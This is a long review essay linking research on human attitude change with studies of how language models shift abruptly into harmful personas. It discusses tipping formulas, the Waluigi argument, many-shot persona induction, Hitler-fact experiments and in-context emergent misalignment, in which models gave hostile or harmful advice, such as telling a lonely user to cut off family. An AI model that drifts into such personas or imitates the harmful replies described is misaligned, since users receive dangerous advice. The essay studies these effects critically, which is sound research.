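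People's resistance to attitude change depends partly on their age. Krosnick and Alwin, in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, used American election surveys to compare two hypotheses. The first is that people get steadily more resistant throughout life. The second is that they are open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then much less so. The surveys supported the second, which also fits the Bennington results.

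In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire showed that an attitude can be nearly universal and still weak. He chose beliefs that almost nobody in America questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. People who read an attack on such a belief often became less sure of it, because they had never needed to defend it. Giving them supporting arguments in advance helped only a little. Having them first read weak objections with replies helped much more, even against objections they had not seen. McGuire called this method inoculation, after the use of a weakened virus to build immunity.

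Values may have the same weakness. Bardi and Goodwin describe experiments in which researchers only asked people to write down their reasons for holding a value. Doing so changed how important people said the value was, unless they already had good reasons for it. A value that has gone unchanged for years can therefore shift the first time someone is asked to justify it.

### Agreement without acceptance

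People can also change what they say without changing what they think. Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, noted that little was known about how going along with a group relates to accepting its norms. Kelman later distinguished three processes that can produce the same answer. In compliance, a person agrees in order to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. In identification, they agree because they want to be like someone or keep a relationship with them. In internalisation, they agree because the view fits the values they already have.

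Kelman predicted when each kind of agreement should disappear, and tested the predictions in 1954 on students at a Black college. They heard a recorded interview whose speaker argued that some private Black colleges should remain all-Black even if the Supreme Court ruled against segregation. Some heard a speaker who controlled the college's funding, some a likeable student leader and some an expert on the subject. Each student then answered questions three times:

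| Speaker | Signed answers the speaker would see | Anonymous answers just afterward | Anonymous answers a week or two later, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the funding (compliance) | agreement | little agreement | little agreement |
| Likeable (identification) | agreement | agreement | less agreement |
| Expert (internalisation) | agreement | agreement | agreement |

The results broadly matched this pattern. A researcher with only the first set of answers could not have told the three groups apart.

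In a much harsher case, Chinese camp staff tried to convert American prisoners to communism during the Korean War. They controlled food, medical care and mail, separated friends, and began with trivial requests before making larger ones. Many prisoners signed petitions or made broadcasts, and newspapers at home wrote about brainwashing. Edgar Schein, an army psychologist who interviewed men as they were released in 1953, found a lot of collaboration but few converts. For most prisoners, the agreement ended when they were released. Twenty-one Americans refused to go home at first, but most of them later left China.

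The interviews may also be misleading, because the army was investigating collaborators and a returning prisoner had good reason to deny any sympathy with communism, whatever he believed. His answers at home could have been compliance too. The refusals are better evidence that a few men had changed their views, because those men gave up a great deal to stay in China.

### Stored or constructed

If people's answers vary so much with the setting, perhaps they have no settled attitude to report. But in *Attitude Strength, Attitude Stability, and the Effects of Analyzing Reasons*, Erber, Hodges and Wilson quote several older definitions that describe attitudes as lasting states, and cite a study in which civil rights workers' political attitudes changed little over 20 years. On the rival view, people form an evaluation from whatever comes to mind each time somebody asks. The political scientist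 Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers express no attitude at all, because the same people answer so inconsistently from one survey to the next.

Some experiments are hard to explain if people just look up a stored answer. Thomas Strandberg of Lund University and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a political questionnaire, then showed them the altered answers as their own. Participants corrected only about half of the changes, and many gave reasons for views opposite to the ones they had just expressed. PsyPost's *Experimentally manipulated changes to political attitude can last over time* (2018) reports that a week after such false feedback, participants' attitudes were still shifted toward the altered answers, and the shift was larger if the experimenters had asked for reasons.

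The participants seem to have constructed an attitude on the spot and then remembered it, or the reasons they had given for it, well enough for it to affect their answers a week later. This complicates both views, since a constructed attitude can become a stored one. Strong attitudes such as party loyalty look stored because people give the same answer in many settings, while weak ones depend more on how and when people are asked.

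Surveys alone may not be able to settle the dispute, because someone who rebuilds the same attitude from the same memories every time will answer as consistently as someone who retrieves a stored one. Some researchers no longer take a side. Kurdi (2024), for example, uses the term "evaluations" to avoid assuming that long-term memory contains attitudes at all.

### Delay, counter-argument and behaviour

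Whatever people store, this research provides three ways to check whether a change is more than a momentary answer. The simplest is to measure again later. Kelman's design shows why the later measurement should also take place in a different setting, without the person who applied the pressure, since compliance can last as long as somebody is watching. A control group is also needed, because people's answers vary between surveys even when nobody tries to influence them. The right delay depends on the claim. Two weeks can expose compliance, but five months after children saw the gambling film, their attitudes had returned only partway to where they started.

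The second check is to give people a good argument for their original view after they have changed their minds. Broockman and Kalla showed voters arguments against a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and those who had had the conversation still supported the law more than the control group did. Most persuasion studies leave this step out, so they may show that a new attitude lasts, but not whether it would withstand a counter-argument.

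The third check is behaviour, which researchers neglected for a long time. In *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change* (1964), Festinger was surprised by how little anyone knew about whether a changed opinion affects later behaviour. He found only a handful of relevant studies, and their results did not show the expected link. Kelman went further in *Action in Attitude Change*, arguing that significant attitude change always happens in the context of action, meaning behaviour with real consequences for the person. If he is right, a questionnaire whose answers have no consequences for the respondent will miss much of what matters in attitude change.

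Different measures of lasting change can also give conflicting results. In an early trial, people who took a training programme against racial prejudice showed less automatic bias two months later. Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017) repeated the trial with 292 people, more than three times as many, and bias scores fell just as much in the control group as in the trained group. But when they contacted some of the participants two years later, those who had taken the training were more likely to object on a public website to an essay defending racial stereotypes.

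## Formal models of sudden change

Sears argued that an attitude changes once the pressure on it exceeds its resistance. That change could be sudden or gradual. Mathematical models define the difference precisely and predict what should happen when the pressure reverses. Researchers have applied such models to human attitudes since the 1970s. Two newer theories describe how a language model could switch from good replies to bad ones partway through a conversation.

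### A steep slope or a true jump

Suppose the chance that a model favours cameras in parks is p = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 2))), where a is the strength of the case for cameras in the conversation so far. The chance is 12% when a is 1.8 and 88% when a is 2.2. A researcher who tested only a = 1 and a = 3 would see the chance jump from almost 0% to almost 100%. But the curve is smooth and has a single value of p for each value of a, so lowering a from 2.2 to 1.8 returns the chance to 12%.

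A true jump requires two stable states at the same level of pressure. The system stays in one state until the pressure is high enough that the state no longer exists. It then moves to the other state and stays there even after the pressure returns to its earlier level, an effect called hysteresis. To tell a true jump from a steep slope, a researcher can raise the pressure in small steps, lower it again, and check whether the system retraces its path, which it will do only if the change was a slope.

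In a language model, only the text in the context can hold such a memory. For example, one hostile reply can make another more likely, even if the user goes back to harmless questions.

### The cusp model of attitudes

The mathematician René Thom founded catastrophe theory, which studies how continuous changes in a system's conditions can cause discontinuous changes in its behaviour. Christopher Zeeman made it famous in the 1970s with examples such as a dog that is both angry and frightened and may switch abruptly from cowering to attacking. The theory's most widely used model is the cusp.

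In the version for attitudes, x is a person's attitude, negative if they are against something and positive if they are for it. The push of the information they receive is a, and b is their involvement, or how much the issue matters to them. The attitude changes at the rate a + bx − x³. When b is positive, the term bx makes the attitude feed on itself, so someone who is already opposed becomes more opposed, while −x³ keeps it from growing forever. The attitude settles where the rate is zero, which gives the equation

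x³ − bx − a = 0.

In this example, an involved person (b = 3) starts out opposed, and the push rises slowly from −2 to 2 and then falls. The last column shows someone whose involvement is too low for the attitude to reinforce itself (b = −1).

| Push a | x as a rises (b = 3) | x as a falls (b = 3) | x in either direction (b = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 1, then jumps to −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 | −0.68 |
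| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 | 0.68 |
| 2 | −1, then jumps to 2 | 2 | 1 |

At a = 2 the equation becomes (x + 1)²(x − 2) = 0. The opposed state, now at −1, is about to disappear, and the only stable state left is at 2. As a falls again, the favourable state lasts until a = −2, where x drops from 1 to −2. The gap between the two jumps is the hysteresis. At a = 0, when the arguments balance, this person can be firmly for or firmly against, depending on which side they were on before.

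The model has a counterpart to James's idea of hidden preparation. As the push rises from 0 to 2, the visible attitude moves only from −1.73 to −1. It then moves by 3 with almost no further push, so the last argument the person heard would seem far more powerful than it was.

For any positive b, the jumps come at a = ±2(b/3)^1.5. Doubling involvement (b) from 3 to 6 moves the jumps from a = ±2 to about ±5.7 and makes each one about 40% larger. The model therefore predicts that people who care a lot about an issue will withstand more pressure than others, and will change more when they give way. It also predicts that few people who care a lot will be near neutral, since with b = 3 no attitude between −1 and 1 is stable.

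### Testing the cusp on survey data

With random disturbances added, the cusp model predicts how attitudes are distributed across a population. Attitudes should cluster around one peak among people with low involvement, and around two peaks, with few people in between, among highly involved people who receive mixed information. Van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt (2003), in *Sudden transitions in attitudes*, fitted this version to large sets of data on political attitudes and found support for it, with transitions that depended on involvement and information.

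The model treats involvement as a separate control that favours neither side, but Van der Maas and his coauthors also noticed that in political data it may be correlated with the attitude itself. People on one side of an issue may care more about it, or holding a strong view may make people more involved. The researchers called for better measures of both involvement and information.

A more basic problem with using surveys this way is that the two peaks the cusp predicts in a population would also appear if involved people had joined opposing camps gradually, years earlier, and never moved. To show hysteresis, researchers would have to push the same people in one direction and then the other, and record the pressure at which each change happened. The sudden transformations that Marghetis and colleagues collected don't provide this evidence, because people recalled them afterwards and nobody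 had measured the pressure.

Critics objected early on that Zeeman's examples were only conceptual, and the evidence accumulated slowly. *Fitting the cusp catastrophe in R* (2009) notes that most applications of the cusp were still qualitative, partly because researchers lacked flexible software for fitting it. *The cusp catastrophe model as cross-sectional and longitudinal mixture structural equation models* (2015) gave the difficulty of fitting catastrophe models and comparing them with other models as one reason they were not more widely used. The comparison matters because a flexible curve with two adjustable controls can fit a lot of data. The cusp has to fit better than a steep smooth curve, because a straight line is too easy to beat.

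The choice of controls isn't settled either. In *Minority persistence in agent based model using information and emotional arousal*, Sobkowicz (2013) simulated a population in which each person's opinion follows a version of the cusp that uses emotional arousal in place of involvement. Involvement usually lasts for years, while arousal can rise and fall within one argument. If arousal is the right control, a person could become capable of a sudden jump during a single heated conversation.

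### Attitudes as networks

The cusp model assumes that an attitude, represented as a single number, reinforces itself. Network models offer an explanation. *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2017) describes an attitude as a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviours that influence one another. For example, thinking a politician is honest makes someone more likely to feel hopeful about her, and vice versa.

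A simple network of this kind can be solved by hand. Let each reaction be either +1 or −1, with some randomness, and let m be their average. An outside influence h pushes on each reaction, and the other reactions pull on it with strength K. The average settles where m = tanh(Km + h), a standard result from the physics of magnets. If K is below 1, each value of h gives one average, and the attitude changes smoothly as h changes. If K is 2, an unfavourable attitude persists until h rises to 0.53, when m jumps from −0.71 to 0.99.

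When m is small, this equation is approximately m³ − 3(K − 1)m − 3h = 0, which is the cusp with b = 3(K − 1) and a = 3h. So stronger connections have the same effect as greater involvement.

Dalege and colleagues tested whether strong attitudes have tightly connected networks, using American election surveys from 1980 to 2012. Attitudes to presidential candidates were more tightly connected among people with more interest in politics. More tightly connected attitudes were also more stable and had more effect on how people voted. These results support the link between connection and strength, but not the claim that tightly connected attitudes change abruptly. The connections also come from correlations across many people's answers, which can be strong even if each person's beliefs have little effect on one another.

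The network model also suggests that strong connections between stances could make many of them flip at the same turn, as a sudden change of values requires. If a model's answers about privacy, policing and border control are loosely connected, arguing about cameras should change only one of them.

### A tipping formula for language models

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, propose a mechanism for sudden change inside a language model. The mechanism is based on attention, the step that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. Johnson and Huo represent a neutral prompt (A), desirable output (B) and undesirable output (D) as vectors, or lists of numbers. Each vector can stand for a whole phrase or sentence.

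The theory relies on dot products, which you get by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Attention takes the dot product of the latest text with each earlier piece and gives more weight to pieces with larger dot products. It then uses these weights to average all the text so far. If this average has a larger dot product with D than with B, the model writes something bad.

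Starting from a single prompt A, the number of good outputs before the first bad one is

n* = [(A·B − A·D) e^(A·B/T)] / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/T)],

rounded up, where T is an effective temperature that sets how sharply attention concentrates. Johnson and Huo illustrate the theory with A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). Each piece of text in the context then pulls the next output as follows:

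| Text in the context | Pull towards B | Pull towards D |
|---|---|---|
| A (neutral) | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| B (good) | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| D (bad) | 0.72 | 1.06 |

The prompt favours a good output (0.32 against 0.21), so the model writes B first. The context is now A followed by B. With T = 1, attention gives A a weight of 42% and B 58%. The combined pull is 0.50538 towards B and 0.50546 towards D, so the next output is bad. The formula gives n* = 0.998, which rounds up to one good output before the tip. The margin is so small that any randomness in the draw would make B and D almost equally likely at this step.

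Good text can lead to bad text here because B pulls more strongly towards D (0.72) than towards itself (0.64). This requires D to be a longer vector than B. If the two had the same length, B would always pull at least as strongly towards itself, and a model that began well would never tip. The delayed tip therefore depends on the vectors' lengths as well as on how similar good and bad answers are in meaning.

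Other text in the conversation can speed up or delay the tip. If the context holds two copies of A, the formula gives two good outputs before the first bad one. Adding two pieces of text that lean towards D, each with the vector (0.2, 0.2), reduces that number to one, while adding two that lean the other way, each with (−0.2, −0.2), raises it to four. Johnson and Huo tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and found that its answers about vaccines or hurting people could flip between good and bad depending on what they had already asked it about the shape of the Earth.

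The same arithmetic produces hysteresis. If the user repeats the neutral question after one good output, so that the context is A, B, A, the next output is good. If the model has already tipped and the context is A, B, D, A, the same question gets a bad output. Asking again after each bad reply makes things worse, because each new D adds more pull towards D than the repeated question removes. To get a good output again, the user would have to ask the question three times in a row, with no reply in between.

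### How far the formula has been tested

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six open models with 124 to 410 million parameters. They used three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, with each model, for 18 combinations in total. To locate B and D, they ran six good phrases and six bad ones through each model and averaged the activations in its second-to-last layer. They then predicted whether each model would tip at once or after a delay.

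The formula was right in 16 of the 18 cases, while a trivial rule that always predicts an immediate tip was right in 13 (72%). A rule with 72% accuracy would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time by chance. The cases also aren't independent, because they repeat three questions across six similar models.

The test is also partly circular. As Johnson and Huo define the main measure, both the predicted and the observed immediate tip depend on whether D beats B in the same comparison, made after the model has written one token, so the definition largely guarantees agreement in those cases. In a more independent check, people and a language model judged whether whole sentences were good or bad, and their judgments matched the vector-based measure in 16 of 18 cases. Both mismatches involved negation. A sentence such as "The Earth is not flat" has a vector close to those of the bad answers,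 although its meaning is good.

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) later extended the test to larger models, including Pythia-12B, and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. It also examined 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of earlier messages with undesirable content predicted whether the next reply would be undesirable, but the length of the conversation did not.

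Johnson and Huo argue that only an account like theirs fits this pattern. But some conversations may be about subjects that draw undesirable replies throughout, which would produce the same pattern without any tipping. The correlation between one reply and the next within a conversation was also weak, at 0.09. That is clearly above chance in so large a sample, but far below what we would expect from a state that is hard to leave. The analysis used labels for the content of messages, so it did not test the vectors inside the chatbots.

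This establishes very little about large assistants. GPT-2 and the other models in the main test had only been pre-trained, so they had no trained Assistant persona to depart from. The sentences counted as bad included some that were merely off-topic or garbled, which small models produce often. Outsiders can't read the activations of commercial chatbots, so the evidence for those is a qualitative resemblance between the formula's predictions and published reports of harmful replies. Johnson and Huo accept that post-training could in principle move B and D far enough apart to make good output permanently stable, but they expect new subjects or hostile prompts to cause tipping again.

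The physicists also acknowledge that their theory leaves much out. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts from good to bad* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) compares it to a paper plane, which can't capture all the details of modern aviation. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) presents a version with many layers and refers to the "massive over-simplifications" of the original. Each added layer mixes some of the original prompt back in, which delays the tip. This delay is a reason to doubt that step counts from the simple formula carry over to deep models, even if the competition between B and D does.

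### The Waluigi argument

An older theory works with characters instead of vectors. Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, argued that training a model to have a good property makes the opposite property easier to bring out. The effect is named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. Nardo gave three reasons for it: rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them; describing a character takes a lot of information, but reversing it takes very little; and stories that introduce a hero usually go on to introduce a villain with the opposite traits.

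From this, Nardo drew a tentative conjecture about long conversations, that the bad persona is an attractor, a state the model falls into and does not leave. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's replies are a mixture of all the characters who fit the text so far. A polite assistant might be sincere, or might be a rebel who is only pretending.
2. Some behaviour, such as open hostility, is likely from the pretender and very unlikely from the sincere character.
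3. Because the pretender is part of the mixture, every reply carries some chance of this behaviour.
4. Once it happens, the sincere character no longer fits the text and drops out of the mixture for good.
5. Nothing works the other way. A pretender also behaves politely, so no polite reply can rule the pretender out.
6. A long enough conversation will therefore end with the bad persona.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the mixture works as Nardo describes. Suppose the mixture starts as 90% sincere and 10% pretender, and that the pretender turns hostile in 5% of its replies while the sincere character never does. A single hostile reply would then show that the character is the pretender, but the chance of ever seeing one is at most 10%, however long the conversation lasts. Each polite reply is also weak evidence of sincerity, and after 50 in a row the pretender's share is below 1%.

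The change need not be permanent either. If the sincere character is hostile once in a thousand replies, one hostile reply raises the pretender's share from 10% to 85%, and it then takes 78 polite replies to bring the share back to 10%. This roughly Bayesian updating can produce an abrupt shift and a slow return. Researchers also use it to explain how examples in the context change a model's behaviour.

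Nardo's conclusion requires the further premise that good characters turn bad more readily than bad ones turn good. The share of conversations that are bad in the long run depends as much on how often bad personas recover as on how often good ones turn bad. If a good persona turns bad in 1% of turns and never recovers, 63% of conversations will have gone bad after 100 turns. If the bad persona instead recovers in 4% of turns, the share levels off at 20%.

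Other parts of the argument are also open to dispute. The reply *thoughts on the waluigi effect* argues that if a good property is simple and already common in the training data, training for it need not make its opposite easier to bring out. The mixture is hard to define, because the same probabilities can be divided into characters in more than one way. Nardo also thought that training on human ratings would not remove the pretender, who gives the same approved answers as the sincere character. But pretenders who slip during training get low ratings, so any that survive would have to slip very rarely, or only in situations that training never covered.

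Nardo's evidence came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which in early 2023 turned rude or hostile in some published conversations. Nardo observed that it never became polite again. But users chose to publish these conversations because they went wrong, and many would have stopped soon after the outburst, so there were few chances to see a recovery.

A model that returned to its good persona while the hostile replies were still in its context would refute the strict claim that the sincere character disappears permanently. If models often did this in response to ordinary questions alone, the weaker claim that the bad persona is an attractor would fail too. If a defender replied that the bad persona was only pretending again, no amount of politeness could count against the theory. A fairer test would compare conversations that recovered from an outburst with similar ones that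 never had one. If both turned hostile equally often afterwards, there would be no reason to think that a hidden bad persona remained.

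## Experiments that fill the context with examples

On the Bayesian account, a model's replies depend on which characters fit the text so far, so a researcher who writes that text should be able to choose the character. In the simplest design, the researcher fills the context with N short exchanges in which the assistant answers as a given persona would. The researcher then asks a new question and measures how likely the model is to answer as the persona would. Repeating this for many values of N gives a curve that shows how suddenly the model adopts the persona.

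### Five personas and up to 128 examples

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses five personas that a model's training normally makes unlikely: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 items, and each item asks the model whether it would say a given statement, such as one about doing whatever it takes to get what one wants. The persona's answer is yes for half of the items and no for the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always giving the same answer.

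The researchers put between 0 and 128 answered items in the context and drew 100 random contexts for each condition. They measured the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", which avoids the noise of sampling a single answer. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The work builds on *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024), which found that many examples in the context can weaken a model's safety training.

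The curves were S-shaped. The first few examples changed the answers little, the next ones changed them quickly, and then the probability of the persona's answer levelled off near 100%. Steering the activations towards the persona moved the curve to the left, so fewer examples were needed, while steering away from it moved the curve to the right.

### Prior plus evidence

Bigelow and colleagues explain these curves with a formula that has four adjustable numbers. It starts from Bayes' rule. Let c be the persona, c′ everything that is not the persona, and x the examples. Then

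p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

The left side is the odds that the model is enacting the persona. The first factor on the right is the odds before any examples, and the second is how much more likely the examples are with the persona than without it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log odds equal a starting value b plus the evidence.

Earlier research found that each further example has less effect than the one before, so Bigelow and colleagues let the nth example add an amount of evidence proportional to 1/n^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The total from N examples is roughly proportional to N^(1−α), which makes the evidence γN^(1−α), where γ sets how informative the examples are. If every example counted equally, the evidence would instead grow in proportion to N.

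Steering adds one more term. If the model represents the persona as a direction in its activations, then pushing the activations along that direction with strength m should raise the log odds by a fixed amount, am, whatever the context contains. The full formula is

log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α),

and the probability of the persona's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)). The two sides are even when the log odds are zero, which gives the crossover point

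N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose that b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, so that the log odds without steering are −6 + 1.5√N.

| Examples N | No steering | Steered towards the persona (am = 3) | Steered away (am = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 5% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 18% | 82% | 1% |
| 16 | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 25 | 82% | 99% | 18% |
| 36 | 95% | 99.8% | 50% |

The crossover comes at 16 examples without steering, at 4 with steering towards the persona and at 36 with equally strong steering away from it. Without steering, the first four examples bring the log odds halfway to the crossover but raise the probability by only five percentage points, so someone watching only the answers would think that little had changed.

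The formula doesn't specify what determines b. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies nearly the same formula to models that learn the structure of a graph from examples, and suggests that b is lower for more complex hypotheses, which therefore need more evidence. Post-training is meant to make psychopathic answers unlikely, so it presumably lowers b for a psychopathic persona too.

### How well the formula fits

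For each model and persona, the researchers fitted the four numbers to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 context lengths and 29 steering strengths. They repeatedly left out about three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

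Those figures are impressive for a formula with so few adjustable numbers, but the test was easier than it sounds because it held out only steering strengths, not context lengths. The formula was always fitted to data that included the model's behavior with 128 examples. Predicting the crossover from short contexts alone would be harder, and more useful to a developer. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a consistent error, since doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

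The formula holds only for moderate steering. When Bigelow and colleagues steered too strongly, the answers moved back towards an even split between yes and no, even in long contexts that should have produced a clear answer. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

### Sudden, but not a true jump

Bigelow and colleagues describe the change as sudden and dramatic. Whether it is abrupt in the sense used here depends on how many examples it takes. In the worked case, each example near the crossover raises the probability by about five percentage points, and the rise from 5% to 95% takes 32 examples. If each example took one turn of a conversation, the change would count as gradual.

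But with γ = 6 instead of 1.5, two examples raise the probability from 0.2% to 92%. The larger Llama-3.1-70B behaved more like this and began to match the personas after only a few examples. The same smooth formula can describe a gradual shift in one model and an abrupt shift in another.

Near the crossover, a small change in the steering term also has a large effect. With 16 examples in the context, changing the term from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the persona's answer from 27% to 73%. With no examples, the same change raises it by less than one percentage point. Two versions of a model could therefore give almost identical answers in a short test and very different ones after 16 examples.

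The formula gives one probability for each combination of N and m, however the model got there, so it involves no hysteresis. It also predicts how ordinary answers would reverse the shift. The derivation assumes that an answer against the persona cancels one in its favour, so with k persona answers and j ordinary ones the evidence becomes γ(k − j)/N^α, where N = k + j. In the worked case, 36 persona answers raise the probability to 95%. About nine ordinary answers would then lower it to 50%, and 36 in total would return it to its starting value of 0.2%.

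Bigelow and colleagues used only contexts in which every answer fit the persona, so their data can't confirm that the order of the answers doesn't matter. A direct test would put the persona answers first and the ordinary ones second, then swap them. If the two contexts gave very different results, order would matter and the formula would be incomplete.

The smooth curves don't rule out jumps in individual contexts, because each point is an average over 100 contexts. The researchers note that the formula fits averages better than individual results.

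Activation measurements suggest that the change builds up step by step. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) estimated how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's activations pointed to a psychopathic persona as statements by that persona accumulated in the context. The estimate rose from 0.33 to 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.73 and then 0.95. These values come from the layer that separated the personas best, so other layers would give a less clear picture.

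### Harmless facts about one person

A model can answer a yes-or-no item about psychopathy by doing little more than repeating what it has just read. It would be more surprising if examples on one subject changed its answers on another. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested this in a February 2026 LessWrong post, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, using biographical facts about Adolf Hitler. Each fact was harmless by itself, such as a birthplace near the German border or a taste in music, and none gave his name.

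They placed up to 32 of these facts in the context of Llama 3.3 70B as questions and answers. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half of the time, and the curve of this rate against the number of facts fit the formula of Bigelow and colleagues well. The researchers also asked the model five unrelated questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored from 0 to 100 how closely the replies matched those of a well-behaved assistant, and the average fell from about 92 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the average fell less, from about 91 to 74, because many of those questions had little to do with what Hitler is known for.

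A few facts about someone's life changed replies about power and about women, which resembles a shift in values more than a run of yes-or-no answers does. The change was also abrupt in one case, where GPT-4.1 took on the identity of the murderous robot from the 1984 film *The Terminator* in about 44% of replies after a single example.

Other sets of examples, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, had essentially no such effect with up to 90 examples in the context. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the model needs a coherent character from its pre-training data to switch to. If so, these experiments show how quickly a model can recognise a famous character and speak as him, but much less about whether the Assistant's own priorities could shift towards a combination that matches no known character.

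Ordinary assistant answers in the context can also counteract the shift. When Berczi and colleagues mixed them in, the model changed to the Hitler persona more slowly, as the formula predicts. They then trained the persona into GPT-4.1's weights using the Hitler facts and tried to undo this with ordinary answers in the context. Those answers restored 68% of the lost alignment score after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. In terms of the formula, the longer training had moved b too far for the available examples to outweigh it.

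### When bad advice spreads to other subjects

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that examples in the context can have the same effect without further training. They attributed it to a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context.

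Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested this explanation on larger commercial models. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight questions about either money or extreme sports, each with a reckless answer, and then asked it one of 64 other questions. They counted a reply as misaligned if a second model rated it coherent but clearly harmful or hostile. The misalignment rate was 31% after the financial examples and 32% after the sports examples. These rates hardly changed when the researchers dropped every question that touched on money, danger, health or crime. When asked about loneliness after a move abroad, for instance, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home.

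This effect required both bad advice in the context and a cue to continue in the same way. When Liu and colleagues presented the same bad advice in the form of document excerpts, fewer than 1% of replies were misaligned. When they told the model to continue in the style of those documents, the rate in one test rose to 68%. The same instruction produced no misaligned replies when the documents contained sensible advice.

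Liu and colleagues placed the reckless answers in the assistant's own earlier turns, as they would appear in a real chat, and then asked an unrelated question without asking the model to continue the pattern. At most 5% of Gemini's replies were misaligned, and none of the replies from xAI's Grok 4.1 were. When they added a request to continue, the rates rose to about 50% for Gemini and to between 19% and 35% for Grok. The original format could not show this difference because it put all the examples in one prompt that ended with an empty slot for the next response, which is much like a request to continue the series.

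Models also differ a great deal:

| Model | Misaligned replies after reckless financial examples |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% |

Each of the three zeros comes from only 32 replies, so the true rates could be a few percent. Several open models from the Qwen and Mistral families also showed no consistent effect, some with as many as 128 examples. The effect is real, but not a general property of language models.

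Gemini's response to the number of examples also doesn't fit the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which the probability rises with every example that fits the persona. The rate was about 41% with two financial examples, but it fell to 27% with 16 and 8% with 64 as the model refused more often. Perhaps a long run of reckless advice is also evidence of something else, such as an attempt to manipulate the model. But this comparison used only one set of examples, so the fall may reflect which examples the longer contexts happened to include.

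### Copying a pattern or adopting a value

A model can match a persona's answers by continuing a pattern in the text, or because the persona's priorities now guide its other choices as well. The S-shaped curve doesn't distinguish the two, because it also appears in a task that doesn't involve values. Bigelow and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences from financial news with systematically swapped labels, so that the right answer for a positive sentence was one of the other labels. The model needed many more examples than for the personas, but the formula fit almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96.

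Context can also strongly affect a model's answers when no persona is involved. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of how nearby sentences affect factual answers, found that false statements in the context cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy fell even when the added text was the model's own earlier answer. Some of what looks like a new persona in a small model may therefore just be sensitivity to the preceding text.

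A model's size affects how much it copies patterns from the examples in its context. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used simple tasks in which the answers to the examples formed a pattern, such as 1, 2, 3, but the correct answer to the test question broke it. A 7-billion-parameter model strongly tended to continue the pattern. A 32-billion-parameter model more often did the task itself, though at some points in its training it suddenly lost this ability. Bigelow and colleagues mixed yes and no answers, which guards against the crudest copying, but their main results come from models of the smaller size, which copies more.

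These experiments are also limited because the researcher scripted the earlier persona answers. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, a conference paper on how models infer a persona from context, attributes part of the effect to a drive for self-consistency, meaning that a model acts in line with the behaviour its context already shows. In a real conversation, the model would have to produce the first persona answers itself.

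The formula suggests that a model would rarely shift to the persona on its own. With b = −6, an unprompted model gives the persona's answer about once in 400 questions, and each ordinary answer makes the persona less likely. The model would therefore keep giving mostly ordinary answers unless something else, such as a persuasive user, pushed it towards the crossover. The experiments measure what happens once 16 of the persona's answers are in the context, but they don't test how a conversation would come to contain them.

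The yes-or-no items measure only how the model describes itself. A model might agree that it would do whatever it takes to succeed, yet not choose success over someone's welfare when the two conflict. Bigelow and colleagues also tested each persona only on its own items, so they did not check whether the model gave less weight to opposing values on Schwartz's circle when it answered unrelated questions.

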